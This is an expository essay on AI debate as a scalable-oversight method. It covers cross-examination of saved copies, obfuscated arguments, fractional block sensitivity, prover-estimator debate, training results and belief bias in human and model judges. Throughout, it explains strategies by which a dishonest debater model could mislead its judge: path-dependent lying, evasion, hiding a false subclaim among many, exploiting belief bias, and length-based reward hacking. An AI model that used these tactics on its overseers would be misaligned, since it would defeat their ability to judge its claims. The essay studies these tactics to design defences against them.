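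The judge can't rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. But longer messages also cause problems. During training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept critics from explaining their objections fully.

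Barnes and colleagues describe a computation in which asking the proponent to clarify isn't enough. It runs for an exponential number of steps, and its state is too large to fit in the debate transcript. The proponent claims a false final state and describes the halfway state vaguely. The challenger can handle this in the first round. Only one halfway state follows from the start, and only one leads to the claimed end. Because the claimed end is false, these two states differ in at least one bit, so the challenger asks for that bit and disputes whichever half of the computation the answer makes false.

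After more rounds, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague too. A vague description of the midpoint may then fit exponentially many states consistent with the first half and exponentially many consistent with the second, even if no state is consistent with both. No practical number of questions will then be enough for the challenger to learn which half to dispute.

### Questioning a saved copy

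Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point. A proponent who has to explain in round six what they meant in round two knows where the debate has gone since. A copy saved in round two doesn't. In the prime debate, cross-examination works like this:

1. The proponent writes that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10, and the system saves a copy of the proponent.
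2. The challenger asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols for less than, greater than and equal to.
3. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10.
4. On this definition the second count is false, so the challenger disputes it. If the copy had included 5, the challenger would have disputed the inference.
5. If the proponent later switches to the other definition, the challenger quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

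The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it. Under the 2019 rules, questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters. A debater could ask the same question around ten times, asking a fresh copy each time, and choose which answer to show.

A challenger can defeat a proponent whose copies answer at random by asking several copies the same question. Suppose each copy is equally likely to say that "between" includes 5 or that it doesn't. The challenger picks either definition, disputes the part of the argument it makes false, and needs just one copy to have given that definition. The chance that none of ten copies did is 1 in 1,024. If the copies favour one definition, the challenger picks that one and is even less likely to fail.

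Letting debaters choose which answer to quote can also hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copies word an answer badly 5% of the time, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this danger but would take more of the judge's time.

In the iceberg example, the challenger asks whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the challenger disputes the inference, because the total need not have risen. If the copy says both, the challenger disputes the premise, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower. The copy might also refuse to answer or reject both options. Barnes and colleagues hoped the challenger could then rephrase the question and, if the copy still wouldn't answer, quote its responses as evidence of evasion.

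Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the underlying trick "path-dependent lying", in which the dishonest debater claims that a statement is true on one path through the argument and false on another. It describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and then asking whether the statement is true.

This is easy to do with language models. A developer can run several copies of the model or remove the earlier messages from its input, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their protocol also uses separate copies to toss fair coins. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random, so is the result, because neither copy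 has seen the other's number. This stops a dishonest debater from choosing a long run of lucky outcomes, a problem that the original debate proposal left open.

"Cross-examination" can also mean a method that doesn't need saved copies. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) uses the term for the protocol in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. The first debater writes down every value before the opponent chooses, so they can't reinterpret any of them later. When an argument is too long to write out, a saved copy can serve the same purpose.

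### Substitutes for human debaters

OpenAI's experiments used people, who can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for copying, one of which was *backtracking*. If the proponent explains an earlier statement in a way the challenger didn't expect, the debate returns to the round where the proponent made that statement. The proponent confirms the explanation, and the challenger may then make different moves. If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters could predict every answer they needed, which has the same effect as committing to the answers at the start.

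Backtracking depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back. Even honest debaters have to tell each other a lot in advance, or surprises will keep interrupting the debate. Barnes and colleagues accepted these limits because they only needed a way to use people to study a mechanism meant for machines.

The other substitute was *teams of two*. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate begins. If the challenger suspects the proponent has changed a definition, the proponent's partner reads the debate and the proponent's notes up to the original statement, then answers the same question. The challenger's partner sees the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which came from the proponent's partner. A correct guess wins the debate.

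Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this rule, and a commenter soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with only a 20% chance of persuading the judge should accuse its opponents of changing a definition, whether or not they have. The accusation also lets a struggling debater bring in a partner who can read the debate so far.

Another commenter suggested asking yes-or-no questions and making a team lose if its two members disagree. But a dishonest challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might well answer differently. A dishonest pair could also agree in advance to say yes to everything.

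By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had dropped the guessing. Instead, the partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the questions about it. This encourages debaters to leave clear notes, but partners can still misread each other's notes in ways a copy of the same model would not.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It can't go further if the judge reads only a polynomial-length transcript, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible exchange, one at a time, using about as much memory as the transcript takes up.

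With cross-examination, debate can decide any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a yes answer has a proof that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Such a proof is too long to write down in a debate, but a saved copy of the debater can answer questions about any line of it without knowing which lines the debate has reached.

Barnes and colleagues show how this works with the long computation. The challenger can ask a copy saved at the start for any bit of the state at any step. If the copy's answers are consistent, the challenger can treat them as a complete record of the computation and always dispute a half that contains an error. Eventually only one step remains, with few enough bits for the judge to read. If the proponent keeps to the copy's answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the proponent changes a bit, the challenger asks the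 copy for that bit and shows the contradiction.

The challenger can't ask the copy about every bit, so it has to know roughly what the copy will say. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one model and so know the same things. A commenter objected that identical debaters might still spend their effort on different things, each studying its own case. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), but that there was "a fair amount of uncertainty" about such details.

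Both the PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that when debaters' computation is realistically limited, they could rely only on arguments the debaters had the resources to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an unlimited opponent, but the protocols cover only computations a person could have checked by reading the full record.

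### Evasion and unstable training

Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about cross-examination, but they thought a dishonest strategy might defeat it, most likely by combining evasion with inconsistency. A copy might say that a claim is badly framed and neither true nor false. They argued that the proponent then can't use that claim to support anything, because the challenger can quote the copy's answer. But the proponent could try to avoid saying anything specific enough to disprove or contradict. They also worried that cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to cause confusion and force a draw.

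Even when the meaning of a statement is settled, a debater can still choose which true statements to make. In the 2023 protocol, debaters report probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can push every report slightly in the same direction and still win. The debater can use these small errors to convey information the judge never asked for, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes that the cross-examiner also compare reports across recent rounds to catch a steady bias, which gives the judge more work.

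Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own, so training might never settle down. A dishonest debater wants its copies' answers to surprise the opponent but agree with its own later statements, and the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and a team loses if its members play different moves. A team that always plays rock will lose to paper, but if its members choose at random, they will play different moves two-thirds of the time.

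They reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples but gave no success rates. Google DeepMind's training runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* didn't include cross-examination. One model wrote a solution, criticised it and in some runs replied to the criticism, and the judge read the whole exchange. Even though there were no saved copies to question, the researchers had to cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each training step) to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable.

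## When the challenger cannot tell which part is wrong

Cross-examination can settle what a statement means, but the challenger still has to choose which statement to dispute. Being able to dispute either a subclaim or the inference helps only a challenger who knows which is wrong. A challenger who doesn't know has to guess, and a wrong guess can lose the debate. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can feasibly find the flaw, even if both know there is one.

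### One false statement among a thousand

In the formal example from Barnes and Christiano, the proponent has to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. It offers two statements, "A" and "if A, then F". Both debaters give A a 50% chance of being true. For example, A could be the statement that a certain digit of pi, too far along for anyone to compute, is even.

If the judge reads "if" in the material sense, exactly one of the two statements is false, and the challenger can't tell which. If the challenger disputes A, the proponent defends it using another uncertain statement, B:

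- 1.1: If B, then A.
- 1.2: If (if B, then A), then A.

If the challenger disputes "if A, then F" instead, the proponent defends that using a third uncertain statement, C:

- 2.1: If C, then (if A, then F).
- 2.2: If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F).

Suppose A is true. Statements 1.1 and 1.2 both end in A, so they are true. But "if A, then F" is false, because F is false. If C is true, 2.1 is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and 2.2 is true. If C is false, 2.1 is true, and 2.2 is false because it leads from 2.1 to "if A, then F".

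Now suppose A is false. "If A, then F" is then true, so 2.1 and 2.2, which both end in it, are true. By the same reasoning as before, 1.1 is false if B is true, and 1.2 is false if B is false.

| A | The other statement that matters | The only false statement |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 1/4. Each further round doubles the number of statements, but only one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, so a challenger who has to guess in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

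Statement 1.1 is "if B, then A" rather than simply B because the conditional is true whenever A is. If the proponent used plain uncertain statements throughout, it would sometimes support a true statement with a false one. These errors would accumulate, and after ten rounds about a third of the statements would be false, so a challenger could easily find one by guessing.

The trick fails if the judge requires entailment. The digit of pi is unrelated to F, so A doesn't entail F whether or not the digit is even. The challenger can dispute that step in the first round and win without knowing the digit. The proponent can't fix this by finding an A that does entail F, because F is false, so A would also be false and the challenger would know to dispute it. To hide a flaw from the challenger under this judge, the proponent needs either an inference that is hard to assess or several subclaims that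 entail F only together.

### A valid inference with a hidden false premise

In the factoring example, the proponent claims that the very large number RSA-2048 is prime because no prime up to X divides it and no prime between X and RSA-2048 does. These two subclaims would clearly establish the claim, so an inference challenge is useless and it makes no difference which of the two readings of "if" we choose.

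Both debaters know that the claim is false, so at least one subclaim must be false. But if the challenger could always tell which one, it could follow the false subclaims down, halving the range each time, and find a factor within about 2,048 rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

The honest debater also has a good argument: it can run a test that shows the number isn't prime, and support the test with two subclaims, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as not prime. The dishonest debater can give the same reply that the honest debater gave to the factoring argument, that one of the subclaims must be wrong though it doesn't know which.

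A judge who checks a few steps of each argument will probably find no errors, because the honest argument's steps are all correct and the dishonest argument's steps are almost all correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their rules could reliably separate the two only if someone checked enough steps of the honest argument to establish that none was wrong. With enough computation for that, the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model check every step, so they wouldn't need a recursive debate.

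They didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is better evidence that none exists than failing to find a factor is. They were more worried about arguments that don't differ so obviously in how easy their mistakes would be to find.

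### Obfuscation in ordinary arguments

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Their method is an informal version of the logic example. The proponent picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and help establish the answer if the judge assumes it. The proponent then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the proponent has either reached a true claim or collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false one.

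These subclaims bear on the answer, so a judge who requires entailment can't dismiss them as easily as a claim about a digit of pi. In the physics arguments, nobody could tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake.

The judge could not simply distrust long arguments in which every part has to be right, because honest arguments often had the same form. One honest argument about icebergs already had more than 20 statements when only one branch had reached a leaf. Asking whether an argument reflects how the debater reached its answer would not help much either, because even an honest expert may rely on intuition that the judge doesn't share, and may then have to build a different argument for the judge.

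A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems and feeling that one approach makes things messier than another. The expert may have a good reason to be suspicious and still be unable to explain it to a judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether the proponent could know what it claims to know. In the factoring case, the challenger picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the proponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly answers no, the challenger can reveal the factor. If the copy answers that it can't tell, this suggests that the proponent couldn't in the original case either.

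For this to work, the challenger must create a similar problem with a known answer. For some problems based on cryptographic functions, finding even one solved example is infeasible. The debaters would also need to show that the new problem is about as hard as the old one. Otherwise the copy could admit that it can't solve the new problem while the proponent still claims to have solved the old one. The post gives no general way to show that the two problems are similarly hard.

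### Objecting that a conclusion is too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed rules under which the challenger doesn't need to find the flaw. The agreed aggregator handles the inference, as described earlier. The challenger can then object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few subclaims, and if that is correct, the proponent loses immediately. If the challenger doesn't object, it chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument.

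Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proponent says 66 of them are correct and support the claim. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, and at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a wrong one.

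Suppose the proponent says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single wrong answer among those 50 could reverse the majority, so the challenger might have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking the wrong one. The challenger should instead object that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual answers.

Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many inputs an algorithm must read. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers changed. With 66 papers in favour, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Three such blocks fit into 66 papers without overlapping, so the ordinary *block sensitivity* is 3.

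The fractional version allows blocks to overlap. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines it as the most weight that one can distribute among the sensitive blocks without the blocks that contain any one element weighing more than 1 in total. If *w*(*B*) is the weight on block *B*, the problem is:

- Maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*.
- Keep every *w*(*B*) at 0 or more.
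- For each subclaim *i*, keep the sum of *w*(*B*) over the blocks that contain *i* at 1 or less.

This is a *linear program*, a problem of making a sum as large or small as possible within limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a *dual*, a companion problem with the same best value. This one puts a weight *t*(*i*) on each subclaim instead of on each block:

- Minimise the sum of *t*(*i*) over all subclaims *i*.
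- Keep every *t*(*i*) at 0 or more.
- For each sensitive block *B*, keep the sum of *t*(*i*) over the subclaims in *B* at 1 or more.

The best solution to the dual gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Any 17 of them then have a total weight of 1, and all 66 have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. With a very large number of papers and the same two-thirds majority, the value is 4, the figure Li and colleagues give.

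| How the answers support the claim | Fewest errors that could reverse it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 2 arguments must hold; the proponent says both do | 2 | 1 |
| Most of 99 papers must support it; the proponent says 66 do | 17 | About 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers must support it; the proponent says 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All of *n* subclaims must be true; the proponent says they are | 1 | *n* |

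The challenger should sample subclaims with probability proportional to their weights in the dual. Suppose the rules limit the fractional block sensitivity at the proponent's answers to at most ρ, and the answers meet this limit but lead to a false conclusion. The set of wrong answers must be a sensitive block, since correcting them all would correct the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, while all the subclaims together have a weight of at most ρ, so the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer.

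If the chosen subclaim is wrong, the proponent has to defend it in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* rounds of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would be enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the full tree would mean checking 970,299 leaves. Repeating the debate doesn't put an honest proponent at risk, because a proponent with correct answers and a suitable tree wins every time.

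### The simplest inference is the most fragile

An argument that needs all its subclaims to be true, called a *conjunction*, usually has the easiest inference to check. The judge only has to see that the subclaims together cover everything the claim needs, as the two ranges do in the factoring example. But a single false subclaim makes the argument fail, so a conjunction also gives the proponent the best opportunity to hide an error.

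A conjunction of two subclaims has a fractional block sensitivity of 2. Over ten rounds, the challenger is therefore guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, the same as in the logic example. At that rate, catching one with 99% probability would take about 4,700 random debates, while checking all the leaves would take only 1,024 rulings.

An honest proponent can also lose because of this. If the proponent presents a proof with 100 separate steps as a single list, the proof has a fractional block sensitivity of 100. It then fails the sensitivity test under any limit below 100, even if every step is correct.

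An argument that relies on a majority of papers is much less fragile, but it is harder to judge whether a majority establishes a claim. In the earlier case where journals seldom publish negative results, the challenger could sample any number of papers without finding a wrong answer, because the mistake is in the inference.

Li and colleagues also proved that a cleverer way of sampling could not do much better. They treat the challenger and the judge as a single checker that can ask for human rulings on leaves. The checker sees the whole tree, but human judgment is a *black box* to it, so it can learn what people would say only by asking. Suppose it asks at most *m* questions, every leaf needs a different ruling, and every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then some change to the rulings would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at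 most *m*ρ⁻ᵈ.

The proof relies on the checker being unable to examine every sensitive block often. There must be at least one that it seldom examines, and the errors can go there. To be right at least 99% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checker needs at least 0.98ρᵈ questions. With ten rounds of two-way splitting, that means questioning at least 1,004 of the 1,024 leaves.

Li and colleagues' result rules out a general method for finding hidden flaws efficiently from rulings alone. It doesn't apply to a challenger who also has other knowledge of the subject. A mathematician who reads a false lemma, for example, may see the mistake immediately. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the challenger's own ability to solve problems, but they don't have such a protocol.

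If an argument can survive a few errors, the judge may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a single AI system answers questions about a long computation and the judge checks a small sample of the human judgments it used. These protocols work when changing a small fraction of those judgments can't change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust in this way by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. However, their method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while debaters can invent the next part of an argument as they go.

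### Giving probabilities instead of choosing a target

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids making the challenger choose. The prover takes the place of the proponent. The estimator takes the place of the challenger but only assigns probabilities. Each round works like this:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. This also determines a probability for each one.
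3. The prover chooses a subclaim that it thinks has the wrong probability, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round. At the end, the judge rules on a leaf.

If the prover correctly says whether the last probability was too low or too high, it gains the difference between that probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If it is wrong, it loses that amount. In earlier rounds, it can also earn smaller rewards by predicting how the estimator's probability for a claim will differ from the one implied by the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

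Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a probability of 90% but the claim a probability of 0%. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero, so the prover can't expect to gain from either challenge unless it can find the false subclaim.

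A dishonest estimator can use the same approach against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still say that exactly one is false, giving each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can correctly reply that 90% is too low, but it gains only 0.1. If this happens in three successive rounds, the error in the final probability shrinks to 0.001, and so does the prover's gain. The estimator does better by lying, because under rules designed for a ρ of 4, honestly accepting the claim would have given the prover 1/256, or about 0.004.

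To prevent this, the guarantee for honest provers requires *stability*. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A conjunction of ten subclaims is not 4-stable, because if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be certain to be wrong, while 4-stability would allow at most a 40% chance.

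The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed it. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of error in each subclaim, and its stability condition is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ. The later protocol by Li and colleagues therefore handles the same class of problems. Its guarantee also holds for each individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

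Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument it can fully answer has an expected score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. The estimator can reduce this error by using more computation, but the bound on its size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one.

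*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described the protocol for a general audience. In a comment, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments, because it didn't solve the examples in the original post. It had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that looked the same, and a stability requirement excludes many of them, including any proof that needs every step to be correct.

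Barnes still saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Or a protocol might be able to detect whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look for a flaw. Irving agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people and more datasets designed to test for the problem.

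Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another way to handle conjunctions. Debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on less exact evidence. Then nobody would need to guess where a long proof went wrong. This works only for arguments that someone can formalize, so it wouldn't help with most of the physics debates.

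### Training models on prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the protocol using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

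Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The researchers updated the estimator in every iteration, using the judge's rulings on the subclaims to make its probabilities more accurate. These rulings gave the estimator more help than it would get under the protocol, where the judge rules only on the last claim. The researchers updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning.

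Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point barely changed, so Guan and Hou thought an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same way. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters also failed to improve reliably. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

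In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%, even though it could see the passage. The theory assumes that someone has already ruled out subclaims that don't support the claim above them, but the training did not directly reward the prover for decomposing claims well. Neither model can learn much about the original answer from a ruling on an irrelevant subclaim.

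Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from their training signal, and argue that it isn't just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't really establish this, since the models were small and the prover had at most 20 updates in the main run. The debates were also shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the results provide little evidence about whether the protocol can deal with obfuscation. They recommend first checking that the judge's rulings are reliable and that subclaims support their parent claims, then training the estimator alone, and testing hidden flaws only once joint training works.

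Larger training runs have had more success with a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate took more training steps than the baseline to reach its best accuracy, but it kept the judge's performance stable. The critic in those runs never had to choose a branch of a large tree when it couldn't identify the one containing the mistake.

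## How well judges can tell whether a conclusion follows

A challenger who finds an invalid step still loses if the judge can't see what is wrong with it. People and language models sometimes misjudge whether a conclusion follows, and some of these mistakes are predictable enough for a dishonest debater to exploit.

### Judging one step without seeing the rest

The closest experiment with people is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at the research organisation Ought. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Either way, they then built a small tree to support the claim, with a few subclaims and quotations from the review under each. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations as rebuttals.

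The judges did not see the review, and each judged a step without seeing the rest of the tree. For the top step, a judge saw the claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. A judge in a debate answers almost the same question when a challenger disputes an inference. For the lower steps, a judge estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

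The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. These contained 207 steps, of which 49 led from subclaims to a claim and 158 from quotations to a subclaim. Several judges rated each step, so a tree received about 32 ratings on average. Judges who saw only a claim, with no argument, did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims.

The trees helped, but how much depended on how the researchers combined the ratings. Under one rule, which they chose after seeing the data, a single rating below about 23% usually failed a step. This rule accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. A more lenient rule, which required about three-quarters of the ratings on each step to be above 50%, accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average rating was usually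 above 50% even when the claim was false.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the subclaims gave no evidence that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement* in particular, and the reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history.

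The second expert could rebut only by quoting the review, so they couldn't point out this gap by saying that the subclaims had left something out. So nobody in the experiment could make a proper inference challenge. The results suggest that judges often miss a gap when left to themselves, but the experiment didn't test how they would rule once a challenger had explained it. The researchers proposed letting experts rebut with claims supported by quotations.

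True claims failed for other reasons. In 8 of the 12 cases under the less severe rule, the experts had made mistakes in writing the claim or building the tree. Some reviews were also hard to quote. In one, the reviewer conveyed a good opinion of a film through a paragraph about the small cruelties its heroine suffers, but no single sentence showed much about the film's quality. A true claim also had to pass at every step of its tree, whereas a debate may need only one ruling.

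Ought's researchers scored whole trees, so their figures don't include an error rate for the 49 inferences from subclaims. The claims may also have been unusually suitable, because the expert who wrote each claim also built its tree.

### Believable conclusions

Ought's researchers checked that their judges had no strong opinions about the claims beforehand. In most debates the judge will have some opinion, which can affect the ruling. Psychologists call it *belief bias* when people accept an argument because its conclusion is believable or reject one because its conclusion is not.

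Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from each. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true. One set of premises was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

The premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everyone knows that to be true. The premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

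The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Students were twice as likely to accept a believable conclusion that didn't follow from the premises as an unbelievable one that did. They answered correctly 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. The group was small, but two further experiments in the same paper also found that belief affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones.

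*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, discusses one explanation called *selective scrutiny*, in which people look at the conclusion first and think about the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Another explanation is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. If so, clearer instructions might help, but if the problem is selective scrutiny, a judge who never examines the step needs someone to make them look at it.

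In a debate, a dishonest proponent could exploit this bias by defending a plausible falsehood with true subclaims that don't establish it. The challenger would then have to dispute the inference before a judge who already agrees with the conclusion. A proponent that won this way in training would learn to do it more often. It could also use the invalid step to support the most believable intermediate conclusion in the tree, so a judge would be less accurate in a debate than on average with ordinary arguments.

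Belief bias can also make an honest proponent lose. More than half of the students rejected valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, so when the truth is surprising, a dishonest challenger could dispute a valid step and often win. This would be a serious weakness, because supervision by debate is most useful when the right answer isn't what people expect.

The students in Evans and colleagues' study heard no objections. A challenger could have asked them to imagine that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette, and many might then have seen that the conclusion didn't follow. The challenger could also have replaced the familiar words with unfamiliar ones. This could have kept the students' beliefs from interfering, as in the earlier example about free functors, where the judge had no opinion about functors. Replacing words works only when the step depends purely on the form of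 the sentences. A judge has to know what displacement is, for example, to decide whether a rise in the ice's displacement makes a tub overflow.

### Everyday arguments and prior opinions

Belief also affects how people rate arguments that aren't presented as logically valid. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 people in the United States how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each person then rated, on a six-point scale, the quality of one 75-word argument for or against each claim. Some arguments gave good evidence, some relied on a public figure's opinion, and some included a statement in the middle that supported the opposite conclusion.

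Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed participants' ratings by about 1.95 points. The largest difference between types of argument was 1.45 points, between good arguments and appeals to authority. Arguments containing a statement for the other side scored only 0.79 points below good ones. Participants could tell good arguments from bad, but their opinions affected their ratings of both about equally. However, they were rating general quality, and a judge ruling on one specific objection might do better.

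Letting prior beliefs influence a judgment about evidence isn't always a mistake. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out that probabilistic theories of reasoning don't need to treat logic and belief as opposed. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 80% likely before the debate, and the proponent's subclaims are irrelevant to it. The claim is still 80% likely if the subclaims are true, so the judge could correctly answer 80% to the question that Ought used, and the argument would pass even though the subclaims didn't support the claim.

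In a debate about evidence, the judge should therefore answer a different question, such as how much the subclaims add to the case for the claim, or whether they would convince someone with no prior opinion. People may find it hard to set their own opinions aside, just as the students found it hard when Evans and colleagues asked them to consider only the passage.

### Belief bias in language models

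A model will make most of the rulings in training, so its biases matter as much as people's. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises several studies that found similar effects in models. In one, by Bertolazzi and colleagues, models choosing among conclusions tended to pick plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises.

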